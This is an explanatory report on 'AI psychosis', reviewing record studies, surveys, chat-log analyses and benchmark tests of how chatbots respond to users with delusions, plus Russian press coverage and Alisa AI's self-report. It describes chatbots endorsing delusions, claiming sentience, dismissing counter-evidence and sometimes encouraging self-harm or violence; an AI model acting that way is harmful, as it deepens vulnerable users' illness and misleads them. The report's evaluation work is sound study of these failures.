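These seven patients may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study, so the two counts shouldn't be added together. The study found about 12 cases a year after May 2024, so one psychologist's seven would be more than half of a year's cases. Clinicians may refer such patients to a few specialists in delusions, like Sheffield, or the record search may have missed some of the seven. Another patient in the canvass, a healthcare professional taking ADHD medication who became convinced that her dead brother was communicating with her, is almost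 certainly Ms A. The same few people can appear in a case report, a newspaper and a record review, which makes the evidence look more extensive than it is.

Only one account in Becker's Behavioral Health's summary includes the total number of people the clinician evaluated. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in a year and concluded that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. That is about 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 21%. The figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to violence, because the group included only people who had already been charged.

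### The wave that did not come

When Torous began reading about AI psychosis, he expected a wave of such patients at his clinic in Boston. In April 2026 he told the Harvard Gazette that the wave had never come. He said his colleagues generally agreed that people were not arriving at hospital saying that AI had caused their illness.

His experience and the *Times* accounts can both be accurate if cases are rare. If 100 clinicians at Vanderbilt shared the roughly 12 cases a year equally, each would see one about every eight years, and most would not have seen one recently. But the United States has tens of thousands of psychologists and psychiatrists, so a newspaper could find 100 with something to report. Those who had seen a frightening case would also have had more reason to reply.

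Torous and the *Times* were also talking about different things. The newspaper collected problems that chatbots had created or worsened, whereas Torous was talking mainly about psychosis that a chatbot had caused. He thinks chatbots more often amplify delusions, help build them or become their subject. A psychiatrist who shares that view could treat several patients whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced without thinking that chatbots were causing a wave of psychosis.

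Clinicians can also miss cases among the patients they see, as the Danish emergency staff did. Torous runs a digital psychiatry division and is probably more likely than most psychiatrists to ask about chatbots. Some of his colleagues may never ask, so the lack of cases at his own clinic is better evidence than the consensus he describes, although it comes from only one clinic.

Clinicians can learn from self-selected accounts like those in the *Times* that something happens and what forms it can take, such as messages from the dead, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many clinicians had nothing to report.

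In April 2026, the American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists to take a survey, described in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said that their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 68% said that patients felt supported or validated by a chatbot. For someone with a delusion, feeling supported or validated may be part of the problem.

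But only 1,242 psychologists, 6.3% of those invited, completed the survey, so the respondents had largely selected themselves. Even if all of them had patients who talked regularly to chatbots, 15% would be only about 186 people, less than 1% of those invited. "Distorted thinking" is also a much broader term than psychosis, and can include the exaggerated negative thoughts of someone with depression.

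The 15% is the share of psychologists who had at least one such patient, not the share of patients affected. If each psychologist had 60 patients, about one affected patient in 370 would be enough to produce that figure. The other 85% of psychologists would have seen no cases, as happened at Torous's clinic while he was expecting a wave of them.

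## What chatbots say to people with delusions

The Vanderbilt raters called the chatbot an amplifier in 18 of 28 cases without seeing any of the conversations. Other researchers have collected such conversations, or staged them to compare chatbots, but they usually know little or nothing about the users' health, which the Vanderbilt raters could learn about from medical records.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

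A team led by Stanford University carried out the first in-depth study of real conversations of this kind. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

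Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team advertised for people willing to share their chatbot logs for research on whether chatbots can cause unintended harm. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred some of the users. The team then left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Because the sample was far from random, the study can't show how common such conversations are. It also lacks official diagnoses and a comparison group of people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well.

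The team wrote 28 codes, each for something a user or a chatbot might do in a message, such as express a delusion or discourage self-harm. There were far too many messages for people to code, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, coded them. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the code fitted the message. Most codes counted as present if they scored at least 7, and the most sensitive ones if they scored at least 9.

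By this method, users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots endorsed delusional beliefs in 29.4% of theirs. Chatbots also attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. In one log, a user who believed the chatbot was sentient showed it articles with arguments against this. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

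Two of the 19 users account for nearly half of all the messages, but these results are not mainly due to them. The percentages are averages across users, and pooling all the messages gives almost the same figures, 15.3% and 28.6%.

The 29.4% is a share of all the chatbots' messages, including replies to messages in which the user expressed no delusion, not the share of delusions that a chatbot affirmed. Chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users expressed them, perhaps partly because a long reply counts as an endorsement even if only one sentence endorses a delusion. A chatbot can also keep referring to a delusion after the user has changed the subject.

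The coding was rough. Three people checked each of 560 decisions, and the majority agreed with the model 77.9% of the time. Most of the errors came from the model applying a code when it shouldn't have. In 280 randomly chosen checks, the model applied a code in 49 cases, while the human majority did so in only 25. The true rates of delusional messages may therefore be well below 15.5% and 29.4%. If the model overcounted to a similar degree for users and chatbots, chatbots still endorsed delusions more often than users expressed them.

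The figures for replies to people in crisis need even more caution. Two of the researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper reports that chatbots encouraged them in 33.3% of cases, though it also gives the figure as 17%. The researchers did not confirm each reply as they had each user message. When they checked ten replies that the model had marked as facilitating violence, they agreed about three. If that proportion held throughout, the 33.3% would fall to about 10%. But a single such reply can matter a great deal, and one of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

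Where the team could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the study is largely about one product.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to link patients' chat logs to their medical records. Published accounts of the study give no results. It could include both diagnoses, which the Stanford-led study lacked, and conversations, which the Vanderbilt study lacked. It could also help validate ratings based on notes alone.

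### Who influenced whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same logs to test whether chatbots only repeated what users already believed. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over time. They compared a version in which users and chatbots influence each other with one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

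The two-way version fitted far better. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports a test statistic of 2,988, where anything above about 16 would have given a p-value below 0.001. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while the chatbots' effect on users lasted longer. Chatbots' earlier messages also had a strong and stable effect on their later ones.

The imaginary woman who thinks her employer is having her followed might mention a grey car. The chatbot's next few replies are then more likely to treat the car as suspicious, but this effect soon fades. If the chatbot agrees that the car is suspicious, both she and the chatbot are more likely to be writing about it long afterwards.

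These patterns are predictive, and something other than the chatbot's earlier replies could produce them. If the woman's illness worsened in May, her messages and the replies to them would both become more delusional that month, whatever the chatbot had written in April. The model also tracks what people typed, which may differ from how firmly they believed it.

### What "26 times" means

A chat log records only how one chatbot replied to one person, so researchers also send identical messages to several models to compare how well they respond.

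Shen, Hamati and colleagues published the best-known of these tests, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. Its corresponding author, Amandeep Jutla, commented on Ms A's case. The researchers wrote prompts containing psychotic symptoms and paired each with a control prompt without them. An invented example of such a pair is "The newsreader is sending me instructions, so how do I answer him?" and "The newsreader asked viewers for comments, so how do I send him one?" They gave the prompts to three versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-5 and the free product, and blinded clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was.

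All three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic prompts. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* quotes the researchers as writing that the rate would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context". JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better than the free product, but that the confidence intervals of the three versions overlapped. The release adds that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so perhaps more likely to rely on the free product.

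A widely quoted figure from the study appears in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The figure compares the free version's responses to psychotic prompts with its responses to matching control prompts, which were much better. Readers could easily take the headline to mean that the free version is 26 times worse than a paid one, which would be hard to reconcile with the overlapping intervals.

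The figure is also very probably an odds ratio, the usual result of this kind of analysis. If so, "26 times more likely" exaggerates the difference. Suppose 10% of replies to control prompts were inappropriate, which is odds of 1 to 9. Odds 26 times as high would be 26 to 9, or 74%, so the free version would reply inappropriately to psychotic prompts about seven times as often as to control prompts.

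Psychotic prompts will inevitably draw more poor replies than harmless ones, because it is hard to give a dangerous answer to a harmless question. The rate of poor replies to psychotic prompts is therefore more informative than the ratio between the two rates. The test also used single messages, whereas the people in the Stanford logs often wrote hundreds or thousands.

### A long conversation with "Lee"

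*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how a long conversation changes chatbots' replies. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. In September 2025, a researcher played Lee in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

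The researchers then gave this transcript to five models as though each model had written Anima's part. They followed it with test messages in which Lee proposes, for example, to stop his medication, cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. They sent most of these messages three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after the first 50 turns and once after all 116.

Raters who did not know which model had replied scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several measures. The risk score is the average of the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score is the average of the ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help and calming the conversation.

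| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Already risky at the first message (1.65), with no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
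| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o encouraged the delusion, while Claude and GPT-5.2 resisted it. With no earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design experiments on the simulation and told him his interpretations were becoming fixed. When he asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it offered one asking them for support instead.

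Gemini often gave sensible advice for delusional reasons. After 50 turns it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabiliser, on the grounds that this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Such advice is fragile, because Lee might stop the drug if he decided that it interfered with the cataloguing. Once the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini accurately described its own errors. It could evidently generate the right assessment, but had not done so late in a long delusional conversation.

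GPT-4o was risky without being especially flattering. It scored only 1.00 for praising Lee but 2.13 for accepting his delusions. The researchers used the original version from May 2024, not the notoriously sycophantic update of April 2025. A chatbot can evidently go along with a delusion while giving the user little praise, so a test that measures only flattery could miss the problem.

The experiment used one fictional man with one delusion, and the researchers collected only one reply to nearly every test message. The inserted transcript made the models easy to compare, but it attributed replies to them that they hadn't written. Claude, for example, might never have let a conversation reach the point where it was calling itself Anima. GPT-5.2's good result doesn't apply to every version of GPT-5, since an earlier one helped write the transcript.

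### Newer models and real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from real people instead of the fictional Lee. It included 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. A model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply contained any of 16 behaviours. Four of these, including endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient, made up a "delusional" category.

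The chatbots' original replies scored 86.2% for delusional content. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, but much of that drop is because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress.

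Other companies' models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Larger models were not reliably better, and making GPT-5.4 reason longer before answering had no statistically clear effect.

GPT-4o scored 50.3% for delusional content, compared with 32.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. This difference may help explain why most of the Vanderbilt cases came after GPT-4o's release. It is better evidence than GPT-4o's reputation that the model was more likely to go along with delusions, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the conversations contained earlier messages from GPT-4o, which may have made it easier for GPT-4o to continue in the same way.

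Replies tended to get worse as the earlier conversation got longer. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with another 350 messages of history. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content as the history grew, whereas Nicholls and colleagues had found that GPT-5.2 became safer. Both results could be right, because a few dozen messages may give a model enough information to respond to an obvious delusion, while hundreds more may gradually shift its replies towards the user's view. Claude's slight decline in safety between 50 and 116 turns would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

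*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a delusion that develops slowly. Each model received the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The imaginary user starts with stress at work and a question about online privacy, then begins to suspect that technology is manipulating him and the people around him. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never treated the messages as a sign of a possible mental health problem. GPT-4o did not do so until day 22.

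Chatbots that spotted the problem did not always give useful advice. One version of GPT-5.1 was consistently describing the user's state in clinical terms by day 21, but it never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on day 3, when he had only slept badly and worried about being watched through his devices. The researchers consider that too early, because an anxious person might need reassurance and a chance to talk before a referral.

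In several of these studies, models treated delusions as fiction. Grok sometimes wrote in its brief notes before answering that Lee appeared to be role-playing, but it never checked with him. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model in the *DelusionEval* tests, often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by treating the conversation as a story or role-play. The mistake is understandable because people do write stories with chatbots. One of the 19 people in the Stanford logs started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

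Most of these tests reach the models through an API, a connection for software developers, instead of the public app. An app may add hidden instructions or remember earlier conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API and the app in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. When they retested the same API two months later, the results reversed. A score therefore applies only to a particular model, reached in a particular way, at a particular time.

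*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, tested no models newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Their scores are no guide to models released later in the year, particularly since newer models were not always better than older ones.

### How agreement could strengthen a belief

The studies together suggest how a chatbot could turn a suspicion into a delusion. The imaginary woman's story breaks down into six steps, and researchers have observed the early ones much better than the later ones:

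| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user mentions a suspicion | She asks if the grey car outside could be watching her | Observed in real chat logs |
| 2. The chatbot agrees or adds to it | It calls the car suspicious and suggests who may have sent it | Observed in logs and tests, but much less with some models |
| 3. Agreement leads to more agreement | Its later replies take the surveillance for granted | Observed in tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly became safer |
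| 4. The user returns to the idea | She writes about the car more often | The pattern is in the logs; that the chatbot caused it is an inference |
| 5. The user becomes more certain | She stops asking her sister whether it sounds plausible | Inferred, with some support from users' own accounts |
| 6. The user becomes more ill | She stops going to work and ends up in hospital | Inferred |

A little arithmetic shows why step 5 is plausible, even for someone who reasons well. Suppose that the woman starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that her employer is having her followed. She assumes that a chatbot agrees with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones. Each time it agrees, she should then double the odds:

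- before asking: 1 to 9, or 10%
- after one agreement: 2 to 9, or 18%
- after two: 4 to 9, or 31%
- after four: 16 to 9, or 64%

Her reasoning is sound, but her assumptions are wrong. If the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement isn't evidence that she is right, and she should still be at 10%. Its answers also aren't independent, because it produces each one by continuing a text that includes the earlier ones, so she is counting one source as four. A friend who knows that the chatbot flatters people could point this out, but she may have stopped asking friends by step 5.

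Real patients may not reason like this. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may jump from 10% to near certainty after one odd coincidence, and the chatbot's agreement would add little. Others may use a chatbot heavily because they are already certain of a delusion and want to talk about it. In both cases, steps 1 to 4 would still appear in the logs.

### From a reply to a patient

The controlled tests measure what a chatbot writes. They can't show whether it makes people better or worse, because the users aren't real. Lee is fictional, and software plays the vulnerable users in *SimAI* (2026), which notes that such tests describe how models behave towards simulated users, not real patients.

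Nobody knows how to convert a *DelusionEval* score into an effect on health. GPT-5.4 produced less than a third as much delusional content as GPT-4o in the test, but it wouldn't necessarily make a third as many people ill. Perhaps one enthusiastic reply at a bad moment causes most of the harm, in which case even GPT-5.4's score of 15.6% would be too high. Or perhaps most people who receive such replies would have become ill anyway, and the difference between the models would hardly show up in a hospital's records.

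A reply that looks safe to a clinician might not help either. Ms A, for example, relapsed although ChatGPT had largely not encouraged her. Nicholls and colleagues worry that GPT-5.2's tendency to recast a shared belief as metaphor could feel to a user like withdrawal, or even gaslighting. The user might then switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine real users who said they had lost touch with reality after heavy chatbot use. Interviews like these can cover step 5, which appears in a chat log only if the user writes about it. But the nine had already concluded that a chatbot was involved, and people who have recovered from a delusion may misremember how it began.

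Researchers could observe step 5 as it happens by collecting patients' chat logs and asking them every week how sure they are of a belief and whom else they have talked to about it. If patients usually became more certain in the days after a chatbot agreed with them, and not before, that would be much stronger evidence of amplification than anything in the logs so far. It would not be proof, because a bad week can lead someone both to press a chatbot for agreement and to become more certain.

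## How Kommersant reported the study, and what Alisa AI said

The Russian daily Kommersant published three items about the Vanderbilt study online on October 12, 2026, five days after the study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry*: an explainer on the method at 16:46, the main article at 16:58 and a short news summary at 17:00. The main article's title, "Бот простит" ("The bot will forgive"), differs by one letter from the Russian phrase "Бог простит" ("God will forgive"). Kommersant's summary mistakenly refers to the article as "Бог простит".

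### What the newspaper got right

Most of the numbers in the article and the summary are correct. Both give the right figures for the size of the AI psychosis group, its share of all patients and its first episodes, and correctly describe its patients' ages and diagnoses.

Kommersant's explainer is the most careful of the three and describes all three groups of patients correctly. It is also more accurate on one point than Lishchuk's October 7 report for N+1. Lishchuk wrote that patients had used ChatGPT, while Kommersant wrote that it "was mentioned", which is all a keyword search can show.

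The article's subheading reads "Talking to a neural network can cause AI psychosis". Kommersant defines AI psychosis as a condition in which talking to a chatbot can provoke or worsen a mental disorder, so the subheading is nearly true by definition. A reader who has not reached the definition will take it as a causal finding, which the study's design could not support.

### Where the numbers went wrong

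The worst mistake is in Kommersant's main article, which said the researchers had picked out 73 people who "ended up in hospital after a conversation with artificial intelligence". But the notes of 28 of them showed no chatbot use, and another 17 had used a chatbot only for ordinary purposes. The encounters also may not all have been hospital stays.

| Kommersant's version | Where | The study |
|---|---|---|
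| 73 people in hospital after talking to AI | Article | 73 patients with psychosis and a mention of AI in their notes |
| 73 patients with AI psychosis | Article's page description | 28 |
| More than half of the sample in a first episode | Article and summary | 17 of the 28 with AI psychosis (61%), but 28 of all 73 (38%) |
| 18 of 28 is 63.4%, and 1 of 28 is 4.6% | Explainer | 64.3% and 3.6% |
| An average age of 32 | Explainer | A median age of 32 |

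Search engines can show a page's description under its link, so some people will have read only the description. It makes AI psychosis look 2.6 times as common as the study found, at 0.034% of patients instead of 0.013%. The explainer, published twelve minutes earlier, has the correct number, 28, in its page title.

The claim that all 73 patients were hospitalised may come from Lishchuk's word for the encounters, "поступления", which in a medical text usually means admissions. A journalist who read about 187 admissions of 73 patients could easily draw that conclusion.

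There are other signs that Kommersant worked from N+1. Both give the same wrong percentages, 63.4% and 4.6%, both cut 28.57% to 28.5%, both count one co-author case where Liu and Lee report none, and both list the same two alternative names for AI psychosis. The origin of the wrong percentages has not been established, though 63.4% looks like a typing error for 64.3%. The two mistakes nearly cancel out, so the four shares add up to 100.1%, which would pass for a rounding difference. Both outlets could also have taken all this from a common source. In either case, their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

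Kommersant also called this the first large-scale study of AI psychosis and wrote that earlier evidence was limited to individual clinical cases. However, Østergaard's group had already published its Danish record review. Lishchuk wrote more cautiously that the earlier evidence was mainly case descriptions, opinions and simulations.

The article also says the 0.013% "echoes" OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance is a coincidence, because the first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of messages.

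### The psychiatrist's view

The only human expert the article cites on the risks is Roman Suleimanov, an associate professor of psychiatry at RUDN University in Moscow. He told Kommersant that a neural network cannot turn a healthy person into a paranoiac.

Suleimanov's claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Earlier, the same article reports three cases in which a chatbot set off symptoms in someone previously healthy, but it does not discuss the conflict. Suleimanov could reply that those three people must have had a hidden vulnerability, and he might be right. But if falling ill proves that someone was never healthy, no case could count against his claim. Sarma, the psychiatry resident in San Francisco, holds a similar view but adds that nobody knows for sure.

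Suleimanov is much harder on the chatbots themselves. He thinks that their humanlike voices, instant replies and appearance of being alive exploit patients' cognitive weaknesses, and that they produce convincing false claims, which a vulnerable person builds into a delusion. He considers free versions especially flawed, but the test behind Dolan's "26 times" headline only weakly supports this.

His main complaint is that chatbots break the basic clinical rule of neither arguing with a patient's delusion nor playing along with it. If a man says that his neighbours are listening through the wall, a doctor who answers that this is impossible may lose his trust, while one who suggests moving the bed has accepted the premise. A neutral doctor might say that it sounds frightening and ask how he has been sleeping. Chatbots often play along, as the tests of GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok showed.

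The first half is less settled, because cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis includes testing the belief. Neutrality may therefore be right for the start of a conversation but not for all of it.

### What Yandex and Sberbank have made public

Kommersant asked the Russian companies Yandex and Sberbank for data, but neither replied. Yandex, which runs the country's most popular search engine, makes the chatbot Alisa AI (Alice AI in English). Sberbank, a large state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat. Their silence shows little, since they may never have counted such conversations, or may have counted them and disliked the result.

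In its *Principles*, an undated statement on responsible AI, Yandex promises rigorous testing before every launch, monitoring afterwards and an immediate response to any threat or incident. These promises are general, and none concerns mental health or delusions. Russia's *AI Ethics Code* is voluntary and non-binding, so it does not oblige companies to publish their test results.

In July 2026 Yandex obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Vedomosti reported this under the headline *«Яндекс» подтвердил безопасность всех генеративных моделей семейства Alice AI* (2026) ("Yandex confirmed the safety of all generative models in the Alice AI family"), but according to the company, the auditors had checked its processes for creating and deploying three models. A company can have orderly processes and still release a sycophantic chatbot,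 as OpenAI did in April 2025.

The question matters because Yandex encourages people to confide in Alisa AI. BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» предложил пользователям ИИ-друзей* (2026) describes characters that the company added to the chat in June, including Stressoboi (roughly "Stress Fighter"), with whom users can discuss their troubles. In July, iXBT's *Обсудить планы или выговориться* (2026) reported that Yandex was inviting people to talk to Alisa AI aloud to make plans or vent. Users can interrupt it mid-word, as they would a friend, which is close to the illusion of a living presence that worries Suleimanov.

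### What a chatbot's "admission" is worth

Kommersant had no answer from Yandex, but it reported in the opening of its article that Yandex's product, Alisa AI, had "admitted" having no mechanism that would make it refuse to play along with a user who has delusional beliefs. The page descriptions of the article and the summary then gave this statement more authority than it deserved. The summary's description lists Alisa AI next to "experts" as having commented on the risks, and the article's description says that "experts" note that chatbots in general lack such a mechanism.

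When a language model such as Alisa AI answers a question about its own safeguards, it draws on its training text and on any instructions the developer has placed before the conversation. It does not look the safeguards up, as an engineer at Yandex could. The instructions may describe some of them, but the model may be unable to detect a separate filter that scans messages before or after it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that a model's account of itself can be coherent without matching its computations, and can change a lot with the wording of the question.

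In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well models predict their own behaviour. They put 12 models, some of them the same model with and without extra reasoning, through nine sets of tests covering topics such as bias, lying under pressure and sycophancy. They asked each model how often it would misbehave in each situation, then calculated the correlation between its predictions and its actual behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly and 0 that they were no help.

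In the sycophancy tests, for example, a user pushed back against correct answers in academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrongly predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject.

Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when they were shown the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted each model's behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. The models' answers evidently reflected some general information about how AI assistants behave, but hardly any that was specific to themselves. Much had been written by October 2026 about chatbots that go along with delusions, and Alisa AI's answer may simply reflect that.

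Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' predictions of their own harmful behaviour were on average 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. Alisa AI's answer, by contrast, was unflattering. That isn't a good reason to believe it, as it might be with a witness who admits to something embarrassing, because a chatbot has nothing to lose. If the journalist's question implied that there was no safeguard, a sycophantic chatbot would tend to agree. A question that implied the opposite, such as "How do you protect users with delusions?", might have produced a confident list of protections.

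Alisa AI's answer could be misleading even if it is true. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the fictional Lee's delusions, but neither model necessarily has a separate part that made it do so. Training can change a model's replies in thousands of situations without adding an identifiable mechanism. Alisa AI could therefore lack a "mechanism" and still usually respond well, or have one that seldom works.

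Self-reports may become more useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites several studies in which researchers trained models to describe themselves and got more faithful reports. Even then, researchers can only tell whether a particular report is accurate by comparing it with what the model does.

### How to test Alisa AI instead

Kommersant could have learned more by writing to Alisa AI as a deluded user would. If a journalist had asked it what the signals from a neighbour's porch light meant, the reply would have shown whether it went along with the delusion that time. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes Grok telling a simulated user that "slipping is the point", which is far more informative than anything Grok might say about its own safeguards.

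One reply is not enough to judge Alisa AI, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If it never went along with the delusion in 30 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 such attempts, the limit would be about 1%. The tester would also need to send matching messages without a delusion, to check whether the chatbot sends everyone who mentions a neighbour to a psychiatrist.

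Long conversations need separate tests. When Moore and colleagues added 100 earlier messages to a conversation, the share of replies with delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points, even after they controlled for the chatbot's earlier behavior in it. This is especially relevant to Alisa AI because, according to CNews's *Большое обновление «Алисы AI»* (2026), a June update made it adapt to the user's style of conversation and remember important details from the dialogue. A new account might therefore get safer answers than one on which somebody has discussed the porch light for three months. The tester should try both and record the date and version, since an update could change the results.

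Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a good reply. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) includes two yes-or-no questions that come close to Suleimanov's rule. One is whether the reply validates the delusion, for instance by agreeing that someone is watching the user. The other is whether it applies a label such as "paranoid" or "delusional" to the user or to what the user believes. Nicholls and colleagues, by contrast, gave a reply a higher safety score for challenging the delusion. A chatbot that followed Suleimanov's rule perfectly would pass on both questions but lose points under Nicholls and colleagues' scoring, so testers should publish the replies as well as the scores.

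Chatbots can be tested this way without a laboratory. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a ten-day side project that compared several models. Izvestia, another Russian newspaper, ran a similar test two months before Kommersant's article. *Доверяй, но проверяй* (2026) reports how ChatGPT and Claude reacted to anxiety and signs of mental disorder, but the test did not include a Russian chatbot.

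www1.ru (2026) reports that Darya Romancheva, a master's student in psychology at Tomsk State University, compared four Russian "psychologist" bots: Asya, Leya, Zigmund.GPT and iCognito. The bots responded to a complaint written by the university's psychological service, from an imaginary patient with a disturbed sense of reality and almost no emotions. One bot responded with empathy and asked good questions about the patient's history, but then went straight to self-help techniques without referring the patient to a specialist. Another linked the symptoms to anxiety or trauma and never checked whether the patient was in an acute crisis. None of the four had a safe procedure for such a crisis.

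Her test did not cover Alisa AI or GigaChat, and the complaint did not contain a delusion. People can feel that the world is unreal while knowing that it is real, so a bot could handle this patient badly without agreeing with a false belief.

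## What clinicians and chatbot makers are asked to do

Sheffield advises psychiatrists to find out how and how much their patients use AI, and then to check in regularly. She told Psychiatric News that a chatbot might lead patients to isolate themselves and talk to people less, which worsens mental health in general.

She also thinks validating patients' experience may help them turn to clinicians and family, instead of AI, to make sense of what is happening. A psychiatrist can validate the experience without agreeing with a delusion, for example by telling the imaginary woman that it must be frightening to feel watched.

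This advice fits Sheffield's view that people in a first episode are looking for answers, but her team didn't test whether patients who get this kind of response use chatbots less or recover sooner.

### Questions for an ordinary appointment

Shaddy Saba and William Weeks argued in *JAMA Psychiatry* that clinicians should ask patients about AI use as they ask about sleep or alcohol. In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Saba suggests mentioning that many people use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried it, a wording that makes it seem normal to say yes.

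Clinicians may need help with what to ask next. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes a case that his team sent to over 100 clinicians. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder has dropped a helpful support group and spends several hours a night with a chatbot. Most of the clinicians were curious about this, but many didn't ask basic questions about the amount and pattern of his use.

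Two groups of researchers have published fuller lists of questions. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, cover five areas: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, offer seven sets of questions. The table combines the most relevant ones for psychosis, with the wording shortened:

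| Question | Based on | What the answer may show |
|---|---|---|
| Many people use things like ChatGPT for support. Have you tried it? | Michigan Public | Whether the patient uses a chatbot at all |
| Which one, how often and at what time of day? | Torous | Heavy use, or use that costs sleep |
| What do you talk about? Do you keep returning to the same topics? | Torous | Preoccupation with one idea |
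| Have you used it to work out what is real? | Hudon and colleagues | Whether Sheffield's explanation fits |
| Has it responded to your beliefs differently from other people? | Hudon and colleagues | Possible reinforcement of a delusion |
| Did that change how sure you are? | Dohnány and colleagues | Whether the patient noticed an effect |
| Has it played a part in decisions about your medication? | Hudon and colleagues | Skipped or refused doses |
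| Do you talk to friends and family less as a result? | Dohnány and colleagues | Isolation |
| Would you show me some of the conversation? | Torous | What the chatbot actually wrote |

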